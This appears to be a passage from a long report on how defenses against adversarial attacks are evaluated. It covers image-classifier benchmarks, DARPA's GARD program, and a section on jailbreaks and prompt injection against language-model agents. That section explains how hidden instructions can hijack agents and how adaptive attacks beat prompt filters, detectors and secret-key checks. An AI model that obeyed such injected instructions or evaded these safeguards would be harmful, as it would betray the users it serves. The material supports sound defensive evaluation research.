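| Adjusts the image until two altered copies get matching outputs | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0% | 518× |
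| Cleans the image with one step on a learned objective | 65.1% | 12.6% | 7.7% | 4× |
| Adjusts the image until a detector of attacks finds it normal | 52.7% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40× |
| Restores the similarity between altered copies of the image | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407× |
| Adds noise, then removes it with a second network | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0% | 176× |

All the defenses were less robust than claimed, and four of them made a robust model weaker. The last one gave an undefended network 33.7% robust accuracy, but Mądry's adversarial training achieves more at normal speed.

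AutoAttack itself caused part of the trouble. When it fails to fool a model on an image, it returns the original image unchanged, which is harmless when testing that same model. But the original evaluation of the differential-equation defense also included a transfer attack, which ran AutoAttack on the underlying model and fed the results to the defended one. The underlying model had withstood AutoAttack on 53.9% of the images, so more than half of the "attacked" images were clean. The defended model scored 60.9% on the transferred images. Croce and colleagues instead transferred the most damaging version of each image that APGD could find, whether or not it had fooled the underlying model, and the score fell to 52.2%.

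The third defense in the table would defeat the whole suite. It nudges each image to make the model more confident in the answer it was already going to give, so it cannot correct a wrong answer. But near-total confidence everywhere flattens the loss that PGD follows and disrupts Square Attack, which depends on the model's scores. Croce and colleagues used RayS, an attack that uses only the model's final label, and measured 66.6% both with and without the defense.

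The ninth defense, by Chen and colleagues, corrects the values inside the network for each image. Chen's team had argued that an adaptive attack was infeasible and attacked only the underlying network, with a budget of 2. A rebuilt version kept 34.5% accuracy under that attack, but 9.5% when PGD followed an approximate gradient through the defense and 5.6% when APGD did.

The successful attacks used published techniques such as APGD, BPDA and EOT, but the best combination differed by defense. This supports Tramèr and colleagues' view that nobody can automate adaptive attacks. It also supports RobustBench's rule against defenses that optimize for each input, though Croce and colleagues acknowledged that such restrictions may hold back useful defenses.

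### Stronger tests and the case for a fixed one

Researchers have also built stronger automatic tests for the models that RobustBench admits. Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack*, found that successful attacks on a given model tend to start in similar directions. Their method learns these directions from its early successes and reuses them. It also drops the images that look hardest to attack, which frees time for the rest. On nearly 50 defended models, it always measured lower accuracy than existing methods and took about a tenth as many steps on average. Work on replacements continues, and *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) tests groups of attacks that, like FAB, look for the smallest change that fools the model.

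For models with ordinary adversarial training, a stronger attack than AutoAttack usually lowers measured accuracy only slightly. RobustBench's leading model in 2021 scored 66.58% under AutoAttack and 66.56% when the model's makers added another strong attack. Stronger attacks matter mainly for defenses with unusual components, such as MeanSparse.

RobustBench's organizers make a good case for keeping a fixed test rather than relying on adaptive attacks alone. An adaptive attack takes a lot of skilled work and is different for every defense, so two defenses that have each survived one may have been tested very differently. RobustML, an earlier site, collected claims and relied on outsiders to attack them, but too few did. A fixed test subjects every model to at least one decent attack, by the same method, as soon as it is submitted. Croce and colleagues treat adaptive attacks as a supplement,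 which is sensible as long as people keep developing them.

Comparing scores across papers also requires everyone to run the whole test. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out FAB because it posed no threat to the models under study, and uses only a quarter of the CIFAR test images. Its scores are about half a point higher than RobustBench's for the same models. The paper's models can still be compared with each other because they all face the same test, but half a point is close to the gap between the top two CIFAR-10 models.

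### RobustBench beside GARD

DARPA is not among the listed funders of AutoAttack or RobustBench. For AutoAttack, Croce and Hein thank Germany's research ministry and its national research foundation. The RobustBench team names the same two, and its Princeton members add the National Science Foundation, the U.S. Army and Navy research offices and two Princeton-linked funds. Some Pentagon money therefore went into RobustBench, but there is no sign that any came from GARD.

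RobustBench tests only whether image classifiers resist tiny pixel changes in photographs, while GARD tested patches, speech, video, radar and poisoned data. RobustBench's organizers warn that a good score doesn't make a model safe to deploy. In a demonstration in their software, an ordinary CIFAR-10 network classified 74.4% of images correctly in heavy artificial fog, while three adversarially trained networks scored between 22.0% and 38.8%, although adversarial training does help on average across many kinds of image damage. In 2021 the RobustBench team named patches as a possible addition, but by May 2026 its model list still covered only small pixel changes and natural damage such as fog and blur.

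GARD also accepted kinds of defense that RobustBench excludes. JPEG compression, Armory's usual baseline, would fail the first entry rule because it rounds its values. Segment and Complete would also fail if it were a classifier, because it makes a yes-or-no decision about each pixel. RobustBench can justify a fixed list of attacks because it excludes the defenses on which such a list is least reliable. DARPA's call also relied on published attacks but had no such exclusions, so GARD depended far more on its evaluators to adapt the attacks to each defense.

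RobustBench's results are public, unlike GARD's, and outsiders can correct them. Amini and colleagues announced a record score in June 2024, and by May 2026 the leaderboard had lowered it. Segment and Complete, a defense from GARD's closed program, came out in 2021. Four years passed before Zheng and colleagues, who had no part in GARD, published an attack that defeated it.

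## Testing defenses of language models

Most new claims of robustness concern language models and the agents built on them, which are programs that let a model read files or web pages and act through tools such as email. The two main kinds of attack are jailbreaks and prompt injections. In a jailbreak, the user tries to make the model produce something its developer has forbidden, such as instructions for a weapon. In a prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in text that the model will read while it works for someone else. For example, an agent summarizing an email might follow an instruction in it to forward the whole inbox.

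Testers usually report an attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the attacker gets the intended result. This rate is a lower bound on the defense's weakness, just as measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on true robust accuracy.

### What changes when the input is text

PGD works because an attacker can change a pixel slightly and follow the gradient. Text consists of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and there is nothing halfway between one token and another. GCG, the best-known gradient attack on language models, uses 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512 queries each) to improve a string of 20 tokens, according to Nasr, Carlini and colleagues in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025). By comparison, Mądry's team tested its CIFAR-10 network with up to 20 steps of PGD. People still find better attacks on language models than programs do, as Rando, Zhang and colleagues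 point out in *Position* (2025), where they argue that the field's problems have become harder to define, solve and evaluate.

Testers of language models also have no agreed perturbation budget. Image testers limit how much an attacker can change an image because a large enough change can turn a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog. A language model should refuse to explain how to build a weapon however the user phrases the request, so limiting changes to the wording would make little sense. Prompt injection is closer to a patch attack, since the attacker controls one place, such as a web page, and can write anything there.

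Without a budget, testers can't use a check that Carlini and colleagues recommended in 2019, confirming that a defense fails when the attacker can change an image without limit. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) explain in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* that this check doesn't work for language models because even unlimited attacks often need considerable human effort to succeed. When an attack fails, testers therefore have no easy way to tell whether the model is robust or the attack was weak.

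The number of attempts partly replaces the budget as the limit on an attacker, so a success rate means little unless the tester also gives the number of attempts. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports that in tests of Claude Opus 4.5, an older Anthropic model, prompt injections against coding agents succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, the rates would be 38% after ten and 99% after a hundred. The actual rate rose more slowly, probably because some cases were much harder than others.

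Judging success is also harder than it is for classifiers, especially with jailbreaks, because it means deciding whether an answer is harmful. Researchers usually leave that decision to another language model. Rando and colleagues warn that many of these judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a success for the attacker, even a useless one. A defense can also benefit from the judge's mistakes. If it blocks harmful answers with a filter much like the judge, both will overlook the same ones, so the defense will score almost perfectly while letting those answers through.

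Prompt injections against agents are easier to judge, because a program can check whether the agent followed the injected instruction, such as by sending an email. AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark, uses such checks. It gives agents simulated office, chat, travel and banking tasks and hides instructions in the material they read.

### The October 2025 retest

Nasr and colleagues, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other institutions, retested 12 defenses using attackers who adapted to each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses, although most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero.

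Three of the defenses modify the prompt. Spotlighting marks off parts of the text so the model can tell the user's instructions from outside material, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside material. Attacks on each succeeded more than 95% of the time on AgentDojo. Attacks on RPO, which adds an optimized prompt to prevent jailbreaks, succeeded 98% of the time.

Three more defenses train the model on examples of attacks. MetaSecAlign had a reported attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo, but the rate was 96% in the retest. Attacks succeeded every time against Circuit Breakers, a defense against jailbreaks, and StruQ, a defense against prompt injection. Nasr and colleagues compare these defenses to image classifiers trained on a fixed set of altered pictures, which also failed against new attacks.

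Four defenses put a separate model in front of or behind the main one to screen for attacks. Attack success rates were above 90% against Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor, and 71% against PIGuard.

The last two defenses depend on something the attacker isn't supposed to know. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the suspicious text, and treats a failure to repeat it as a sign of attack. In the retest, attackers got past it in every case. MELON runs the agent a second time with a different request and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same action in both runs. Attacks succeeded 76% of the time when the attackers knew nothing about MELON and 95% when they knew how it worked.

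The next table gives results for seven of the defenses on two models. The fixed attack is a template that comes with AgentDojo, and the adaptive one is an automated search with up to 800 queries per case. The last column shows the share of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks that the agent completed with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Defense | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, fixed | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive | Ordinary tasks completed |
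|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% | 73% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% | 59% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% | 39% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% | 58% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% | 39% |

Without any defense, GPT-5 Mini resisted every fixed attack, but adaptive attacks succeeded three times in four. Any defense added to the model, even one that did nothing, would have shown a 0% attack success rate on the fixed test. Testers could have caught this problem without inventing an attack by first running the fixed test on the undefended model.

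PIGuard did best on Gemini, but it nearly halved the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed. Nasr and colleagues ran their search once on each of 80 cases, and results varied a lot between runs, so some of the differences on GPT-5 Mini may be due to chance. They expect that more attempts would break the defenses on GPT-5 Mini too.

They also held a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes, and the participants beat all 40 challenges. On the 29 cases that both people and the automated search attempted, at least one person succeeded on every case, while the search succeeded on 69%. This comparison favors the people because many of them tried each case and the search ran only once. But the best participant who attempted all 29 also did better than the search, succeeding on 75%.

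The 12 defenses aren't a random sample, so the retest doesn't measure the failure rate of the whole field. The search also left out defenses that fix the agent's plan before it reads any outside text, because the attack was bound to fail in most of the chosen cases. Nasr and colleagues note that these defenses work only for a limited set of tasks.

Earlier studies had found similar problems. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (Jia, Shao and colleagues, May 2025) tested defenses with both existing and adaptive attacks and found them less effective than originally reported. Attacks in another 2025 study, by Zhan and colleagues, got past all eight defenses tested more than half the time, according to *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026).

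### Adaptive tests in 2026

*BrowseSafe++* (2026) describes a test of seven web-browsing agents on 1,024 tasks. The researchers first tried a fixed injection on each task and then let an attacker revise it, for up to 64 attempts in all. Some injections were meant only to change the agent's answer, and others to make it change something in an application. The table shows four of the seven agents.

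| Model behind the agent | Fixed injection | Adapted injection | Adapted, to change the answer | Adapted, to change the application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.1% | 30.7% | 40.6% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | 65.2% | 81.4% | 28.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.9% | 92.9% | 96.9% | 83.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.6% | 95.4% | 97.0% | 91.4% |

The fixed test ranked the agents wrongly. Kimi K2 looked safer than Claude Sonnet 5 but was about three times as easy to attack once the attacker could adapt. The last column matters most to users, and the agents differ greatly there, so adaptive testing can also show that some systems are much safer than others.

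*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) reports an average success rate of about 92% for adaptive attacks against separate defenses for web agents. Against one defense, SnapGuard, the success rate rose from 15.9% to 80.6% on one of the two agents tested.

The result of a test can depend on its length. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), the strongest defenses that relied on the model itself held for 247 to 277 rounds of attack and then collapsed. A tester who stopped after 200 rounds would have reported that they worked. With a filter on the system's output, nothing leaked in 15,000 attacks. Some defenses fail only partially against adaptive attacks. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, an ICML 2026 benchmark, attackers succeeded 0–1% of the time on the first turn and 8.3–19.0% after 15 rounds.

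There doesn't seem to be a published count of how many defense papers use adaptive attacks. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 41 papers on defenses against prompt injection, found that researchers still test mainly against handwritten templates, and that all five benchmarks it reviewed use them. By contrast, 14 of the 37 attack papers in the survey used automated optimization. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) likewise concludes that most evaluations use a fixed attack strategy.

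Some recent defense papers are more careful. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) reports only results from attackers who know the defense, and names the one defense that its researchers lacked the resources to test this way. *RAISED* (2026) claims robustness only to fixed attacks. Its researchers also tried an adaptive attack, which made no progress against most of the defended models, but they left those runs out of their results because a failed attack is not evidence of robustness.

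Other papers are harder to judge. In *WARD*, Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a defense for web agents against an attacker that learns from its own failures, and they report that the defense withstands adaptive attacks. This is a better test than a fixed list of attacks, but the same team built both the defense and the attacker, which DARPA had tried to avoid in GARD. *APEX* (2026) reports an attack success rate of 0% on two benchmarks. Its researchers also tried an adaptive attack on AgentDojo, found that it did little better than the original attacks, and left it out of their reported adaptive tests. They disclosed this, but the attack's weakness was a reason to look for a stronger one.

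### Rules enforced outside the model

Some newer defenses are designed to limit the damage when attackers fool the model. Ordinary code checks each action against a set of rules before it takes effect. If the user asked only for a summary of an email, the code can block the model from sending anything. Narisetty and colleagues compare this to the fix for SQL injection, an old attack in which hackers typed database commands into web forms. Programmers stopped it by keeping commands separate from data, which worked better than trying to recognize malicious text.

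An agent using one such defense, CaMeL, completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and no injection covered by CaMeL's threat model succeeded. Narisetty and colleagues warn that researchers have tested these defenses mostly on fixed attacks, as they did with earlier defenses that later failed. They tested another, Progent, on a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. Attacks succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent and 4.2% with it, and an adaptive attack against Progent succeeded 2.6% of the time.

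An attacker who knows the defense can still use the fixed attacks, so a good adaptive attack should do at least as well. The lower rate suggests that the adaptive attack was weak, and the best estimate of how often attacks can succeed against Progent on this test is still at least 4.2%. Narisetty and colleagues describe the result as one small data point.

Rules that limit an agent's actions also miss some attacks. The survey of 41 papers includes a test of Progent, which uses such rules, on an older model, GPT-4o mini. Progent stopped nearly all attacks that tried to make the agent use a forbidden tool, but it was little better than no defense when the attack changed a detail of a permitted action, such as the account number on a payment. The agent also completed fewer than 30% of its ordinary tasks.

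### Ignored standard or changed setting

Nasr and colleagues think the field overlooked lessons from its earlier work on images. They write that testing of language-model defenses is "strictly *worse*" than testing in adversarial machine learning was a decade ago, because researchers reuse old lists of attacks or run general-purpose attacks without adapting them. Their own retest used existing kinds of attack, applied carefully and with plenty of computing power.

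Rando and colleagues put more weight on the change of setting, as do Schwinn and colleagues. Carlini and Tramèr co-wrote both Rando's paper and the retest, so the two papers do not come from rival groups. Rando's team also presents the opposing view that the field is finally working on real security problems instead of toy ones. Researchers could define a toy problem for language models too, such as jailbreaks limited to a prefix of fixed length, but they have mostly chosen not to.

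The evidence up to 2025 fits the first explanation better. Judging success is hardest for jailbreaks, but Nasr's team tested ten of its 12 defenses against prompt injection, where success is easier to check. The new setting doesn't force anyone to reuse an old list of attacks. Running the same list on the undefended model takes no new technique, and it would have shown that the fixed test was useless for GPT-5 Mini.

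The second explanation accounts for more of what has happened since. By May 2026, *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) was calling adaptive evaluation a prerequisite for credible safety claims and crediting Tramèr and colleagues' 2020 study for the method. But researchers who accept the rule still lack a dependable attack for applying it. The RAISED team used published code, and it failed. Data Sentinel's creators had run both adaptive attacks and GCG, and reported that their detector caught almost all of them. Nasr and colleagues admit that their own automated attacks are less reliable than PGD. Image researchers can run AutoAttack as a minimum test in an afternoon, but there is no equivalent for language models.

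### Links to GARD

There is no known link between GARD and this work through funding, tools or citations, though one could exist. GARD's call for proposals asked for defenses of systems that process images, sound and video. Its last known evaluation round was in October 2023, and the 12 retested defenses date from 2024 and 2025. The retest's account of how the field learned to test defenses cites the academic studies of 2017 to 2020 and AutoAttack. *Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens* (2025) lists the National Science Foundation, the Department of Homeland Security, IBM and several AI companies and foundations among its funders, but not DARPA, though one paper's funders are weak evidence about the field as a whole.

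Two of the retest's main contributors also worked on projects linked to DARPA. Carlini helped make GARD's self-study course, but had argued for adaptive attacks before GARD began. Tramèr led the 2020 study that acknowledged a DARPA contract.

The academic benchmark RobustBench has a clearer successor in JailbreakBench, a 2024 benchmark for jailbreaks. Five of RobustBench's eight authors also worked on JailbreakBench, and one of them, Edoardo Debenedetti, was the lead author of AgentDojo.

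## What GARD paid for and who used it

GARD's importance can be judged partly by how much DARPA spent, what the money produced, and how many people used the results. These counts are incomplete and some are misleading, but they still provide some evidence.

### The budget

The Pentagon asked Congress for $10 million for GARD in fiscal 2024, the program's last year, according to DefenseScoop. DARPA does not appear to have published a total for the program. GARD has no line in *Information & Communications Technology* (March 2019), a DARPA budget document on applied computing research. That fits the call for proposals, which described GARD as basic research, a category DARPA budgets separately.

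The document does give figures for similar programs of the time. Explainable AI, which worked on software that gives reasons for its answers, got $18.8 million in fiscal 2019, and DARPA requested $26.1 million for 2020. Assured Autonomy, which sought safety guarantees for machines that learn, got $17.5 million in 2019, and DARPA requested $25.6 million for 2020.

These numbers allow rough estimates of GARD's total cost. Georgia Tech's share was $1.3 million. If each of the 15 partners that Draper counted received the same amount, the program cost about $20 million. If GARD instead cost as much each year as Explainable AI did in 2020, four years came to about $104 million. Four years at the 2024 request would total $40 million, but the true figure is probably somewhat higher because DARPA programs tend to spend less as they wind down.

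Even the highest of these estimates is a small part of DARPA's spending on AI. C4ISRNET (2022) reported that the agency requested $412 million for AI in fiscal 2023 alone. Divided among 15 partners, the 2024 request for GARD is about $670,000 each, enough to pay a few researchers and their students. But the field was small too. In the Open Source Initiative podcast, Draper said GARD was the largest project of its kind he knew of, and that the others were smaller efforts in universities and government.

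### What the money bought

DARPA planned several awards for defenses and one for the testbed, according to its call for proposals. It is reasonably certain that the participants included Two Six, IBM, MITRE, the University of Chicago, Google Research, Intel, Georgia Tech and Johns Hopkins. These eight are about half the number of organizations Draper counted.

Draper said that universities did most of the work, so GARD was mainly a research program that usually produced academic papers. But outsiders know it mostly for the software that a few companies built. *DARPA Releases GARD Program to Help Strengthen AI Against Attacks* (Hunter, 2022), a post on a computing-research blog, introduced GARD as a new program in January 2022, about two years after its planned start, when DARPA had just publicized its tools.

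The next table sorts eight products with a documented or likely link to the program.

| Product | Kind | Link to GARD |
|---|---|---|
| Chiang and colleagues' certified patch defense, 2020 | Defense | Researchers acknowledge GARD |
| Segment and Complete, 2021 | Defense | Researchers acknowledge a GARD grant |
| PatchZero, 2022 | Defense | Researchers acknowledge GARD |
| Armory | Evaluation | GARD's own testbed |
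| APRICOT and its green-screen successor | Evaluation | DARPA released APRICOT as a GARD resource, but volunteers took its photographs before the program's planned start |
| Google's self-study course | Evaluation | DARPA lists it among GARD's tools |
| Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) | Mainly attacks | A DARPA contract paid for part of its later development |
| Tramèr and colleagues' study of 13 defenses, 2020 | Attacks | One author's support included a DARPA contract that may be GARD's |

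The table lists no theoretical work, though theory was one of GARD's main aims and Draper said that its university teams were writing theoretical papers. All eight products concern testing or patches, so they cannot show how DARPA divided its money. GARD gets credit for three defenses, a testbed and a course if we count only work that names the program and began after its planned start. Counting everything in the table would add a popular attack library and one of the most influential studies in the field.

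### Stars, forks and downloads

Two Six opened Armory's GitHub repository in November 2019, and Croce and Hein opened AutoAttack's in February 2020, so the two are close enough in age to compare easily. The table lists their GitHub stars and forks. A fork is a copy that someone makes, usually to change the code.

| Software | Stars | Forks | Date of count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armory | 183 | 66 | August 2025 |
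| AutoAttack | 714 | 120 | September 2025 |

AutoAttack has almost four times as many stars as Armory but fewer than twice as many forks. The repository record for Two Six Labs' *ARMORY Adversarial Robustness Evaluation Test Bed* (2019) lists 36 code contributors. Contributors often work from a fork, so they could account for more than half of Armory's 66 forks. This would fit a testbed built for DARPA's performers, with a small group changing the code often and few casual users.

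Armory was also public earlier than DARPA's announcement implies. Two Six put the first version on the Python Package Index in February 2020, 22 months before the announcement, and had published 46 versions by November 2023, about one a month. By August 2025, nobody had changed the main code since January 2024, and the project had been inactive for three months.

Draper said in the podcast that DARPA tries to start things that can sustain themselves, and then leaves. He expected Two Six and IBM to keep working on the tools after 2024. Two Six moved its work to armory-library, which attracted few outside users and was still using DARPA money. ART came closer to what Draper hoped for, since people were still downloading it widely in 2026, but it already had outside contributors before GARD started.

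A project can remain important after its code stops changing. Researchers still use AutoAttack as the standard test, though Croce and Hein last changed its code in May 2024, four months after work on Armory stopped. AutoAttack needs few changes because its settings are deliberately fixed.

### What the counts miss

GitHub's numbers probably understate the use of AutoAttack. Many people run it through RobustBench or ART and never visit its GitHub page. Those who follow Croce and Hein's installation instructions get it directly from GitHub, so they don't appear in the Python Package Index's download counts. ART's download count probably overstates its use, because it includes automatic reinstalls. A company server that reinstalls the library every night adds 365 downloads a year, even if nobody there runs an attack.

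Citations would show which work researchers know about, but not whether they followed it. Nine of the 13 defense papers in the 2020 study included adaptive attacks, so the researchers knew to test against them, but Tramèr's team still broke those defenses.

Use inside government is the hardest to count. A test office might copy Armory once onto a closed network and use it on a hundred systems, adding one download and no stars, and the results might be secret. Matt Turek, a deputy office director at DARPA, said in March 2024 that the agency had given some of GARD's tools to the Pentagon's AI office, which could adapt them to military needs, DefenseScoop reported. This confirms the handover but not that anyone used the tools afterward.

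A year later, in slides for companies interested in its SABER program, DARPA (2025) wrote that no Defense Department organization had proper guidelines to "certify, accredit and employ" future AI red teams, and that the department had no place for them to practice combined physical and digital attacks. DARPA had a reason to stress these gaps because it was making the case for a new program. Red teams also attack whole systems, while Armory tests models. Still, it seems unlikely that adversarial testing had become routine in the Pentagon without proper guidelines for the people who would do it.

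### Whether testing improved, and for whom

If GARD changed how researchers test defenses, the groups it paid should have tested better than others, or improved sooner. One improvement outside the program is easy to date. *AutoAttack*, the page that accompanies Croce and Hein's (2020) code, lists 44 CIFAR-10 models with the accuracy AutoAttack measured and, for 42 of them, the accuracy their makers claimed. The table divides them by whether the paper appeared by March 2020, when Croce and Hein published the test.

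| CIFAR-10 models | Number | Median overstatement | Overstated by more than 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| From papers posted by March 2020 | 30 | 4.0 points | 9 |
| Posted later, or submitted to Croce and Hein | 12 | 0.0 points | 0 |

For the 12 later models, claimed and measured accuracy differ by at most 0.06 points, evidently because the researchers had run AutoAttack themselves and reported the result. The pattern is similar on CIFAR-100, where the claimed accuracy of two earlier models was 5.1 and 9.2 points too high, while the seven later models with claimed figures were off by at most 0.8 points.

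All of this happened within about eight months of 2020, which is fast for a change in scientific habits. GARD probably didn't cause it, since the program had barely begun and DARPA did not fund AutoAttack. The page may exaggerate the change, though, because researchers who submit a model to AutoAttack's creators are the most likely to have run it. A matching score also shows only that both sides ran the same test, not that the model would hold up under a better one.

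The improvement also did not reach unusual defenses. In 2022, Croce, Gowal and colleagues retested defenses that do extra computation on each input and found that their reported accuracy on CIFAR-10 was too high by a median of about 11 points. Researchers had learned to run the standard test where it worked well, but when they tested defenses on which it worked badly, they were still making mistakes that Athalye's team had described in 2018.

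All three GARD-funded defense papers in the table of products include adaptive attacks, meaning attacks that take the defense into account, compared with nine of the 13 papers in the 2020 study. Liu's team, which built Segment and Complete, tried several versions. But three papers are very few, and if each new paper had a nine-in-13 chance of including an adaptive attack, all three would include one about a third of the time. The attacks in the funded papers were also not clearly better than other people's, since Zheng's team easily got past Segment and Complete in 2025.

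A proper comparison would have the same attackers retest the defenses from a few dozen papers, funded and unfunded, published in 2018 and 2022. Nobody seems to have done this. GARD's evaluators came closest by attacking the funded teams' defenses in repeated rounds, but DARPA has not published the scores.

### Three explanations

There are three plausible accounts of GARD's influence, and each would leave different traces.

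| Account | What one would expect to find |
|---|---|
| GARD changed the standard | Researchers outside the program use its scores or its testbed, and testing improves after Armory appears |
| GARD spread an existing standard to more tasks and groups | The methods come from academia, but tests appear for tasks that academic benchmarks ignore, and new groups begin to use them |
| GARD mostly funded work that others would have done anyway | Similar work appears at about the same time without DARPA's money, often by the same people |

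There is little evidence that GARD changed the standard for testing defenses against small changes to images. The rule on adaptive attacks is older than the program, and the big improvement in testing came after AutoAttack. DARPA's own scores, the DFOM and DIBD, don't seem to be widely used either. Even the two GARD-funded teams that built patch defenses for object detectors reported their main results in ordinary mAP. The 2020 study of 13 defenses might change this judgment if the DARPA contract behind it was GARD's. But that paper would very likely exist without GARD, since it came out two months after the program's planned start, lists six other funders, and continued work that Carlini had been publishing since 2017.

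There is a better case that GARD spread the standard, because Armory tested many kinds of input and attack that RobustBench leaves out. In GARD-funded work, Liu's team attacked a satellite-image model that Armory supplied, and the PatchZero paper tested its defense on the green-screen photographs. Outside the program, the PAD paper tested its patch defense on APRICOT in 2024, and the Pentagon's JATIC program adopted both ART and Armory.

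The tools often spread without the standard for using them. A test on APRICOT's photographs, for example, is a fixed test, which the academic standard warns against. IBM's tutorial for Pentagon testers runs ten settings of PGD under the name AutoAttack. In both cases more people tested, which has some value, but not to the standard that GARD's own course teaches.

Much of GARD's work would probably have happened without it. IBM had already released ART, and MITRE's volunteers had already photographed their patches. DARPA's program page describes "a rapidly proliferating field of research," so GARD's funding for new defenses was the easiest to replace. Draper countered that Silicon Valley had done little work on defenses because few of its products were safety-critical. That may be true of companies, but universities had plenty of interest in defenses.

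Armory, by contrast, took 2,030 code changes by 36 people over four years. Much of that effort went into containers, data formats and updated libraries, work that earns a doctoral student little credit. Without GARD, a testbed covering so many kinds of input would probably not have existed in 2021, though parts of it would have come later. Zheng's team, which was not part of GARD, had built a benchmark of 94,000 images with patches by 2025, six years after MITRE's volunteers took photos with their phones.

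### The same people on both sides

This comparison treats GARD as separate from the academics who set the standard, but they were only partly separate. Carlini and Kurakin helped write the 2019 guide to evaluation and then made the self-study course, while working for an organization that DARPA lists among GARD's contributors. DARPA used Mądry's adversarial training as its example of a baseline defense before MIT, his university at the time, appeared on the second-hand list of GARD teams. Polo Chau had built a leading physical attack on object detectors before he led Georgia Tech's part of the program. Turek said that researchers at Google had also helped develop some of GARD's new algorithms.

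Carlini, Mądry and Chau had all published the work that made them obvious choices before GARD's planned start, so DARPA was buying expertise that already existed. It is harder to say what they would have done without the program. Carlini would surely have kept breaking defenses, but might not have written a set of exercises for beginners, which brings a researcher little recognition. If GARD changed how the researchers who wrote the standard worked, it was probably by paying for this kind of teaching and maintenance.
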